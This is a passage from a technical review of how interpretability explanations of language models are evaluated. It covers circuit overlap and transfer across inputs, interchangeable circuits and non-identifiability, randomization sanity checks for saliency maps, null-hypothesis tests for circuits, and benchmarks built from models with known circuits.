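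The tasks also differed. Méloux and colleagues' average excludes verb agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap. Both results can be correct, because the average circuit for a dataset may change little when the prompts are paraphrased, even though the circuit for one prompt is a poor guide to the circuit for a prompt with another structure.

Rai and colleagues also measured how much circuits overlap when the kind of prompt stays the same. Circuits from two separate halves of one variant had a Jaccard index of only 0.58. The median was 0.54 for pairs of variants whose circuits transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs whose circuits transferred in one direction. An overlap of about 0.55 is therefore almost no help in predicting whether a circuit will transfer.

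### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph explains how a model produced its output on one prompt. In 2025, Anthropic researchers built such graphs by training a replacement for parts of a language model, made of features meant to be easier to interpret than the original neurons. Each graph shows which features were active on the prompt and how much each contributed to later features and to the output.

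One of their examples is "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Franco and colleagues traced the same prompt in Google's Gemma-2 2B, which correctly answers "Austin". In their trace, the model identifies Dallas as a city and connects it with the words "state" and "containing". An attention head in a later layer then picks out geographic associations and moves the information about Austin to the end of the prompt. Their trace is of the original model, so it identifies the heads and MLPs involved, whereas an attribution graph describes features of the replacement model.

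Neither kind of explanation shows whether the model would handle another city, or another wording of the same question, in the same way. Researchers have tried two ways of generalizing from single prompts. Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez run EAP-IG on several paraphrases of a question and combine the results into one circuit. This makes the explanation less dependent on the exact wording, but it still covers only one question.

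Franco and colleagues trace circuits for many prompts, group the circuits by similarity, and choose from each group the circuit with the smallest average distance from the others. This circuit is typical of its group, but the evaluator still has to check how well it works on the group's other prompts. Ideally, the evaluator would choose the circuit using one set of prompts and score it on another.

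### When the model is inconsistent

A circuit may fail to transfer because the discovery method is at fault or because the model processes the two kinds of input differently. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) treats such differences as information about the model.

Sun divides a task into subtasks and, for each one, scores every edge by how much ablating it changes the model's performance. The similarity of two subtasks is the rank correlation between their edge scores, which is 1 if the edges have the same order of importance in both. Circuit stability is the average similarity over pairs of subtasks, with common subtasks counting more. Rank correlation avoids the hard cut-off that the Jaccard index needs.

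Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2 2B, with 64 subtasks for numbers of one to eight digits. When Sun linked subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6, they fell into about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number. The number of families depends on the threshold, and at 0.4 all 64 formed a single family. But random errors in the edge scores would be unlikely to produce families that followed the lengths of the numbers so closely.

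The order of the numbers affected Gemma's accuracy, even though it doesn't change the sum. When adding a six-digit number and a two-digit number, Gemma solved 70% of problems with the longer number first and 47% with the shorter number first. But accuracy was sometimes similar even when the circuits differed. With one-digit and eight-digit numbers, the two orders belonged to different families, yet accuracy was 71% in one order and 69% in the other.

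Sun also tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions such as "not (True)". Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value doesn't change the answer. But the model used significantly different circuits with and without parentheses, and adding them lowered its performance by 40%. Parentheses can change the answer when an expression also contains "and" or "or", so a good model should treat the two forms differently. The model again used different circuits for these expressions, but its performance changed much less. High stability is therefore desirable only across changes that shouldn't affect how the model solves the problem.

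In a third experiment, Sun asked two larger models whether statements about sports were plausible. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised their accuracy and their circuit stability. But Sun formed the subtasks by dividing the dataset at random, so this result is about stability across samples of similar questions, not across different kinds of question.

These results link differences in edge scores to differences in performance, but they don't show that one causes the other. Sun acknowledges that two different sets of edge scores can correspond to the same algorithm. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that Sun didn't test whether the differing circuits also function differently. A transfer test could check this for addition by taking the circuit found on two-digit plus six-digit problems and scoring it on the same problems with the numbers swapped. Repeating circuit discovery on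 several samples of each kind of problem would help separate differences in the model from errors in the method.

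## Deciding what it means when two circuits differ

When two kinds of input lead to circuits with different edges, the model may process them differently. But several subgraphs of one model can perform the same task, and a discovery method may return whichever it finds first. Comparing the edges can't distinguish these possibilities, so an evaluator needs further tests.

### Two paths where one is enough

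Take a network with one input, s, and two hidden units, A and B, that each copy it. The network's output is

1 − max(0, 1 − A − B)

For inputs of 0 and 1, the output equals the input, and either unit alone would be enough to produce it. ACDC, the method that removes edges as long as the output barely changes, would prune this network as follows:

1. Start with s = 1, so that A, B and the output are all 1.
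2. Set A's edge to zero. The output is still 1, so delete the edge.
3. Set B's edge to zero as well. The output drops to 0, so keep this edge.

If ACDC visits B first, it keeps A instead. The two possible circuits have a Jaccard index of 0, even though they come from the same network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the paper that introduced ACDC, reports this behavior in a one-layer transformer built with such a gate. A gradient-based method found neither path, because at s = 1 a small change to A or B has no effect on the output.

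*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls an effect with several simultaneous causes overdetermined, and argues that interventions of this kind systematically miss those causes. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that the smallest faithful circuit needs only one edge from each either-or gate, and it doesn't matter which. A model with ten separate two-input either-or gates would therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small and faithful circuits. This may explain part of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found when they resampled prompts.

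Chen, Yang and colleagues search for edges both by repairing a counterfactual run and by breaking a clean run, because each search can find edges the other misses. They classify edges found only by repairing as alternatives to each other, edges found only by breaking as working only in combination, and edges found by both as making separate contributions that add up.

### Why matching outputs cannot settle the choice

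Comparing outputs on more inputs doesn't show which of the two small circuits is right:

| | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1, with A forced to 0 | s = 1, with B forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both circuits match the network exactly on inputs of 0 and 1, and both are wrong by the same amount on an input of 0.5. They give the same output for every possible input, so neither can match the network better than the other on any set of inputs.

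Forcing A or B to 0 is more informative, as in Wang and colleagues' completeness test. Each small circuit has only one path and fails when it loses that path, so only a circuit with both paths passes.

Interventions can still leave several incompatible explanations that satisfy every criterion researchers have, which is called non-identifiability. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Méloux and others listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on logical functions. They found many valid answers both when they looked for a circuit first and then interpreted it, and when they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. There were several circuits without errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network's internal behavior. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size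 of the network.

### Copying common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in real language models by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The counterfactual prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones, so the model has nothing to match.

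All the words in a prompt came from one of four bands, based on their frequency in the training data. The researchers matched the bands for word length and added a control condition that sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three datasets per condition in five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits:

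| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

The overlaps are Jaccard indexes. Circuits from the same band were slightly more alike in every model, and none of the confidence intervals for the gap included zero, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC keeps. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the models have separate mechanisms for rare and common words. But the circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. (The 70M model is bad at the task itself, with an accuracy of 30–67% depending on the band.)

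These averages combine two directions of transfer that gave different results. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two common bands solved 71.7% of prompts from the two rare bands, while the rare bands' own circuits solved about 83%. Circuits from the rare bands showed no such loss on prompts from the common bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits kept somewhat more edges, including most of those in the common-word circuits. That is plausible, but a loss of about 11 percentage points is hard to reconcile with their statement that the circuits produce equivalent outputs.

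The circuits also had a common core. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M. The threshold of three matters, because edges that appeared in all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. One would expect this difference if larger models have more interchangeable edges, since requiring an edge to appear in every condition excludes edges that can replace each other.

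The researchers also report that edges specific to one band help the other bands 81–97% as much as they help their own. However, the measured gains equal the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit in all five models, which suggests that the researchers added all the circuit's remaining edges, not just those unique to one band. If so, this test repeats the transfer test on whole circuits and provides little evidence about the unique edges.

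### The interchange test

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the bands without relying on any circuit. They ran the model on two prompts from different bands, copied the running sum of component outputs at the last word from the first prompt into the second, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's target. At the best layer, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands in the four larger models. Success rates for swaps within a band and between bands differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

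The best layer was the last one in three of the five models and close to the end in the other two. By then the model has mostly computed its answer, so the swap may only copy that answer. The test shows that the bands represent a nearly finished answer in the same way, but the models could still have computed it in different ways.

The models do process rare words differently in one respect. Their preliminary prediction, which researchers can read at each layer, settled 78–90% of the way through the network for rare words and 61–72% for common ones. The extracted circuits showed the same delay.

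### Would the tests have found a real difference?

Failing to find separate mechanisms is weak evidence that there are none, unless the tests can detect such mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, each marked by a cue at the start of the prompt. Under one rule, the model had to copy the word that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query, and under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorized.

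Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads impaired copying but not the memorized answers, while disabling MLPs did the opposite. The researchers had therefore established, before looking for circuits, that these six models used different components for the two rules.

The same tests then gave a very different result. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and their accuracy on the other rule was 58%, compared with about 50% for choosing at random between the two rules' answers. So the method can detect two cleanly separated mechanisms. But competing mechanisms in a pretrained model could share most of their components, and the method might miss them in that case.

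The transfer test on word frequency had roughly an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. This estimate is approximate because the 15 comparisons per model shared circuits and datasets. The test found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues think this advantage comes from the replacement values, because it disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. Neither result is convincing. Under zero ablation, the three largest models could barely do the task, so there was almost nothing to measure. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, but it varied too much to be significant. The experiment rules out separate mechanisms on the scale of the two-rule task, but a small amount of specialization is still possible.

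Two further checks gave similar results. EAP-IG chose largely different edges from ACDC, but its circuits were at most 4.6 points better on their own band, and in some settings they were worse. On a subject-verb agreement task, own-band advantages ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 points, and only the 410M model's was significant. Edges that appeared in at least three of five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. However, the earlier difference in direction did not recur, and the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models.

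### Scoring components or scoring edges

These comparisons depend on testing exactly the edges that ACDC selected. Many studies instead use node ablation, a more lenient test that Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation. It keeps all the outgoing edges of any component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. For example, a head with one selected outgoing edge and 50 unselected ones keeps all 51.

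They measured the effect on the strict core, the edges found in all five conditions. In the 1.4B model, the core solved about 12% of prompts when they kept only its own edges, and 85 percentage points more under the lenient test, which keeps every outgoing edge of its components. In the 70M model, the difference was 22 points. The strict core had a lot of room to improve because it is incomplete, while the full circuits in the 1.4B model already solved 88% at edge level and could gain at most 12 points. The lenient test therefore inflates scores most for incomplete circuits, which are the ones an evaluator most needs to catch.

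The lenient test, source-level evaluation, also hides differences between circuits. Suppose one circuit contains the edge from A to C and another contains the edge from A to D. The test keeps both edges in both cases, so the two circuits get the same score even if only one of them works.

### Many circuits for one task in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that were as different as possible. After finding one circuit, they penalized the next search for reusing its edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit preferred the right name on every prompt. The circuits shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. They found comparable pairs on eight other benchmark tasks and subtasks, with indexes from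 0.051 to 0.110.

Across 20 searches, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one IOI circuit, but only 11 appeared in all 20. Those 11 look very much like a common core, although Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that there is none. The 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy, and if the circuits were random, it would be practically impossible for even one edge to appear in all 20. Appearing in every circuit is also a demanding requirement, since an edge that appears in 90% of circuits has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20.

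The two circuits are also unlikely to be independent mechanisms. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. In the network with paths A and B, removing one path leaves the other working. Here, either the 96 shared edges are essential or the edges outside both circuits interfere. Similarly, removing any of Bayat Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits reduced their model's accuracy to at most 0.44%. Many individual edges seem replaceable in both studies, but neither study shows a complete spare path.

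Chen, Jin and colleagues then reduced the 11 edges to three, which lead from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. These three edges alone reached 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full model had almost no effect, while removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. A search for IOI circuits without these edges failed on the mixed dataset but succeeded when run separately for each name order.

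Wang and colleagues classified the head in this small circuit as pushing against the right answer. It may succeed here because the circuit gives it no information about where to attend, so it lowers the score of every name in the prompt, most strongly the one that occurs twice. If so, the three edges solve the task by a shortcut and the intact model uses them differently, which high accuracy alone can't rule out.

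A stricter criterion made the circuits more alike. When Edge Pruning's IOI circuits only had to favor the right answer, the least similar pair had a similarity index of 0.06. When they had to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest index rose to 0.34. Chen, Jin and colleagues suggest that the stricter criterion keeps edges unrelated to the task. The criterion may also exclude circuits that get the right answer in the wrong way.

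Chen, Jin and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits with the same behavior. If each edge contributes separately to the output, a circuit's score is roughly the sum of its edges' contributions. Four edges contributing 4, 3, 2 and 1 can form two circuits that share no edges but have the same score, since 4 + 1 = 3 + 2. With 100 edges, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten, so many choices will have nearly equal sums. These small differences don't change the model's answer unless the sum is close to the point where another answer would score higher. The researchers prove that, under assumptions of this kind, there are circuits that behave the same but share few edges.

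In this example, however, the full model adds all four contributions. This sum is its only mechanism, and the two circuits select different parts of it. The theorem can therefore explain why searches return different circuits, but it does not show that the model has several mechanisms.

### Reading overlap and transfer together

An evaluator can combine the two measurements. Overlap needs a reference value, such as the overlap between circuits found by repeated searches on the same kind of input. Both circuits should also work well on their own inputs, be about the same size and be scored at edge level.

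| | Each circuit works on the other's inputs | Only one circuit works on the other's inputs | Neither circuit works on the other's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overlap similar to repeated searches** | No evidence of separate mechanisms. Check that the shared parts are specific to the task. | One circuit probably lacks a few edges that the other inputs need. Add them and test again. | A few differing edges matter a lot, or shared edges carry different information. Test what they carry. |
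| **Overlap clearly lower** | Different edges can do the same job. The difference in structure is not evidence of separate mechanisms. | Ambiguous. One mechanism may include the other, or one circuit may be incomplete. Repeat both searches. | The best evidence of separate mechanisms, if circuits from repeated searches do transfer. |

The word-frequency circuits mostly belong in the first column, and the two-rule circuits in the bottom right cell. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* also treats failure in both directions as the strongest evidence of different mechanisms.

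The top left cell should be read with caution because some components are useful for almost every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits made of whole components overlapped even between addition and science questions and were not specific to either task, while circuits made of individual neurons were. Two circuits can therefore share most of their heads and MLPs but implement different algorithms.

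Successful transfer doesn't prove that two circuits compute the answer in the same way. Two circuits that add numbers by different methods would still pass a transfer test on sums. Passing shows that the circuits are interchangeable on the inputs tested, which is enough to predict answers but not to describe the algorithm.

### A family of circuits or a better question

Researchers can accept that there are many circuits and report what the circuits have in common. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. Chen, Jin and colleagues also regard each circuit as meaningful, but as one of many valid versions.

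A majority vote works well when most searches find the same important edges. It can fail when different edges work equally well and each search returns only some of them. If three searches of the two-path network return A, A and B, the vote keeps only A, which is as incomplete as the result of a single search. If four searches split evenly, the vote keeps neither path. A report on a family of circuits should therefore also list the edges that can replace each other.

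A more radical response is that the question is badly posed. Asking for the smallest set of edges that preserves the answer can have many solutions, because the criterion doesn't depend on how the model normally produces that answer. In the two-path network, it is easy to say what happens when A, B or both are removed, even though nobody can say which one is "the" circuit. On this view, researchers should first state which effect they want to know, then check whether their experiments can determine it.

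This objection seems right about the smallest sufficient circuit, but circuits can still be useful. The completeness requirement already rules out both one-path circuits. For language models, the missing experiment is to remove several of the rival circuits, separately and together. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that only such targeted ablations could show whether a model contains independent pathways.

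## Checking the tests against chance and against known answers

A test of an explanation is useful only if bad explanations fail it and good ones pass. Evaluators check the first condition with negative controls, where there is nothing to explain or the explanation is random. They check the second with positive controls, where they know the right explanation because someone built it into the model.

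### Attributions for a network that has learned nothing

An attribution map should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, checked this in four steps:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue with the layer before it, and so on, until every layer is random.
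4. Compare each new map with the original.

Plain gradient maps changed substantially when the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps even when the whole network was random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector. Such a method can't help debug a model, because a broken model would produce nearly the same map.

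The researchers also shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in a picture of a zero, even though the network had learned no general link between a digit's shape and its label.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. When they ignored the signs of the scores, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible in a partly random network. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image appears in the map whatever the weights are. The rank correlation with signs included fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

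The result of a randomization test can depend on how the maps are compared. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of an image classifier to check an attribution method called SplitLRP. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after was about 1.00, which would suggest that the method ignored those layers, but their structural similarity was only 0.45 to 0.56.

### Good methods can fail and noise can pass

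Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute some of the failures to the images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map may highlight it for both a trained and a random network. They therefore designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, they joined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photos for an untrained one, so it passed. They present example maps rather than scores over a dataset, so they show that the method can depend on the model but not that it usually does.

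Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random noise does extremely well on the randomization check, because two unrelated noise maps have almost nothing in common. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, which may help them pass. Running a method twice on the same network would catch one that outputs random noise, but not one that produces the same noisy map each time.

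Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map may stay similar when only the top layers are randomized. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, so the grass should get a low score before and after randomization. Randomizing one layer of ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, left its class scores clearly correlated with the original ones. When Binder and colleagues removed parts of the image instead, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

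Sarpong and Commey call passing the randomization checks necessary but not sufficient. Even "necessary" seems too strong when only the top layers are randomized. A map that stays much the same after every layer is randomized is stronger evidence against the method, provided that the image contains more than one thing the network could respond to. The evidence against guided backpropagation also includes Kavak and Wachinger's finding that its maps hardly change with the class.

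### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photos of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional situations. They had deliberately tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% significance level, 1,000 tests on pure noise give about 50 significant results by chance.

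*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and cites studies in which attribution, circuit discovery and other methods found plausible explanations in networks with random weights. Its own experiments use probes, which are small models trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. The proposed safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis on B random networks and calculate

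p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just low enough to be significant at the 5% level.

Researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative movie reviews using the activations of BERT, an early Google language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. When the probes identified parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat probes on the randomized copies. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the words and survives random processing, so comparing probes only with guessing overstates what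 the network contributed.

The random network used for comparison has to suit the claim being tested. To test whether Pythia-160M represents where places are, researchers kept its learned word vectors and randomized only the later layers. Probes explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates using the word vectors alone, and about 38% using the output of the random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, so training had added some geographical structure beyond that in the word vectors.

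*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating a random network is a minimal requirement. A random network is also an awkward control for circuits, because it can't do a task like IOI, so there is no task score for the circuit to recover.

### Three null hypotheses for a circuit

Shi and colleagues keep the trained model and test the circuit against it. Of the six circuits they examined, two were built into their models and researchers had found the other four: the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, the docstring circuit, and a circuit for induction (continuing a repeated sequence) in a two-layer model. In each of the three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes unless the data provide strong evidence against it.

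Equivalence means that the circuit and the model are about equally likely to get the higher score on an input. The null hypothesis is

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε

where Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's on the same input. Shi and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 0.1, so the circuit may win on 40% to 60% of inputs. To run the test, the evaluator counts the wins. Suppose the circuit wins on 24 of 100 inputs. If its true share were 40%, the lowest that the hypothesis allows, the chance of 24 wins or fewer would be about 0.0006, so the evaluator rejects equivalence. The IOI circuit's actual share was 24%.

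Without a tolerance, the test would reject any imperfect circuit given a large enough sample. Suppose a circuit's true share of wins is 49%. On 1,000 inputs it wins about 490 times, which is easily compatible with 50%. On 100,000 inputs it wins about 49,000 times, which is more than six standard errors below 50%. With the tolerance, a larger sample doesn't make the test more likely to reject this circuit, because 49% is within the permitted range.

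With a small sample, a bad circuit can pass the test. A circuit that won on five of 20 inputs would pass, because a circuit with a true share of 40% wins on five or fewer 13% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often this test or the independence test misses a bad circuit. To get positive evidence of equivalence, an evaluator can calculate a confidence interval for the share and require all of it to lie between 40% and 60%. With 400 inputs and a share near 50%, the 95% interval extends about five points either way.

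Counting how often the circuit outscores the model also ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every input fails, while one with large errors passes if it scores above the model as often as below it.

Independence means that, once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains have nothing to do with the full model's scores:

s(model without circuit) ⊥ s(model)

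Here s is the score on an input, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The evaluator measures the dependence between the two lists of scores, then shuffles one list many times to see how often chance produces a stronger dependence. Chance did so 67% of the time for induction, so that circuit passed, but only 1% of the time for IOI and docstring. Some dependence may be harmless. For example, GPT-2 small's fixed preference for "John" could move both scores on the same prompts even if the remaining components carried no information about who gave what to whom.

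Minimality means that every edge in the circuit matters more than irrelevant edges do. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges and record the average change in score, δ. They repeat this at least 1,000 times. The null hypothesis for an edge e in the circuit is

P(δ(e) > δ(random added edge)) > 0.9

If removing edge e changes the score more than removing a single added edge does in only 700 of 1,000 comparisons, e's share is 70%, and the test marks e as unnecessary. The threshold gets stricter as the number of edges rises, because otherwise some edges would fail by chance. Because the test removes edges one at a time, it can mark both of two interchangeable paths as unnecessary.

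| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built in: reverse a sequence | – | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Built in: share of "x" so far | – | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These verdicts follow the paper's text, because the caption of its results table appears to reverse the marks. The built-in circuits are equivalent to their models by design and score the same, so there are no wins to count. The docstring circuit's pass on minimality is doubtful, because the paper's appendix contradicts it, reporting that fewer than half of the circuit's edges stood out from the irrelevant ones. The failures on minimality were substantial, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half of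 the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the IOI circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

### Comparing circuits with random ones

A circuit can fail all three strict tests and still be much better than chance. To check this, Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits by joining random paths from input to output until they had enough edges. The null hypothesis is now that the circuit is not special:

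P(circuit is more faithful than a random circuit) < 0.9

To reject this null hypothesis at the 5% level, a circuit has to outperform at least 96 of the 100 random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits did so when the random circuits had 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits did so even when the random circuits had 90%.

The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 90%, the chance that it includes all of 100 important edges is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so nearly every random circuit of that size is missing at least one of them. *MechRL* (2026) uses random circuits of the same size as the candidate, which should usually be even easier to beat. Beating them is a minimum requirement, though losing to them would be strong evidence against the candidate.

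Shi and colleagues also compared removing each circuit with removing random edges outside it. For all four discovered circuits, removing the circuit did significantly more damage. But when they filled in the removed edges with values from counterfactual inputs, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing every edge in the model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

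### Models built to contain a known circuit

Researchers often check discovery methods against circuits that people have found, but those circuits may be wrong. In a test on IOI, *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that three methods fully recovered the model's behavior under patching but found only 60–67% of the heads on the published list. Another method found none of them, partly because it mostly chose MLPs, which aren't on the list. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) found that swapping the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP almost always changed the IOI answer, although the usual reference circuit leaves that MLP out. Scoring against that circuit would penalize a method for correctly including the MLP.

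*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by translating a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. One program calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x". Tracr gives each variable in the program its own direction in the network's running sum, turns operations on single characters into MLPs, and turns operations that combine positions into attention heads. For the input "xacx", an MLP marks the characters as 1, 0, 0 and 1, and an attention head averages the marks so far to give 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The other attention layer and MLP do nothing, so a discovery method should leave them out.

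These compiled networks look nothing like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a direction. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ordinary-looking transformers to contain circuits from such programs, using three goals:

1. The network should give the right answer.
2. When the researchers swap a variable in the program and the matching component in the network between the same two inputs, both should give the same output.
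3. When they swap any component outside the circuit, the answer should not change.

The third goal adds to an older method, in which components outside the intended circuit still influenced the output. The collection has 86 models, including a small one trained on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The MIB leaderboard also uses a model of this kind.

When the circuit is known, an evaluator can score a discovery method edge by edge. Suppose a network has 100 edges, of which 10 belong to the circuit, and a method returns 12 edges, eight of them correct. Its precision, the share of returned edges that are correct, is 8/12, or 67%. Its recall, the share of the circuit's edges that it found, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of the 90 edges outside the circuit that it wrongly returned, is 4.4%. A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the method returns more edges.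 The area under the curve is the chance that the method ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A method can have a large area under the ROC curve but very low precision if the circuit is small. In a model with 32,491 edges and a circuit of 100, a method with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate returns 90 correct edges and about 1,620 wrong ones. Its area could exceed 0.9, but its precision would be about 5%.

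Gupta and colleagues used this area to compare five discovery methods on 16 models. ACDC did significantly better than edge attribution patching without integrated gradients, and better than two versions of subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which components or edges to keep. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits found by hand, hadn't shown whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better. ACDC did not differ significantly from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Gupta and colleagues conclude that these two methods are equally good, but 16 models may be too few to reveal a moderate difference.

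Evaluators can also use known circuits to test their criteria. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that a worse circuit can score higher on faithfulness than a better one, both in controlled experiments and among circuits found by real discovery methods.

### Unit tests for attributions

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, take a similar approach to feature attribution. They set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network shows one kind of behavior, much as programmers write a unit test for one function. They derive the correct scores by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually zero, and measure each method's mean squared error. Some of their results were:

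| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | One feature changes another's weight | A value of zero matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 |

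Every method passes the simplest test. Gradient times input fails when a value of zero matters, because multiplying by zero always gives a score of zero. KernelSHAP and the sampling method both estimate Shapley values, so the large gap between them on canceling features is probably approximation error. The errors on interacting features are harder to interpret, because Shapley values divide the effect of an interaction among the features involved, so they can differ from the reference scores and still be correct Shapley values.

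The tests also revealed a fault in Captum, a popular attribution library. In one network, some features have no effect on the predicted class, so they should get zero attribution, but DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalization step to the probabilities instead of the logits. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. An evaluator with only an ordinary trained model, whose correct attributions are unknown, might have blamed the method or the model.

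### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

A method that works on these models may not work on a large language model, which performs many tasks with the same components. Gupta and colleagues accept this but regard their benchmark as a minimum standard, reasoning that a method that fails on such small, simple models won't succeed on large ones. Some gradient-based methods may be an exception. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap gave the right answer. This could explain why these methods did poorly, and they might do better on ordinary models.

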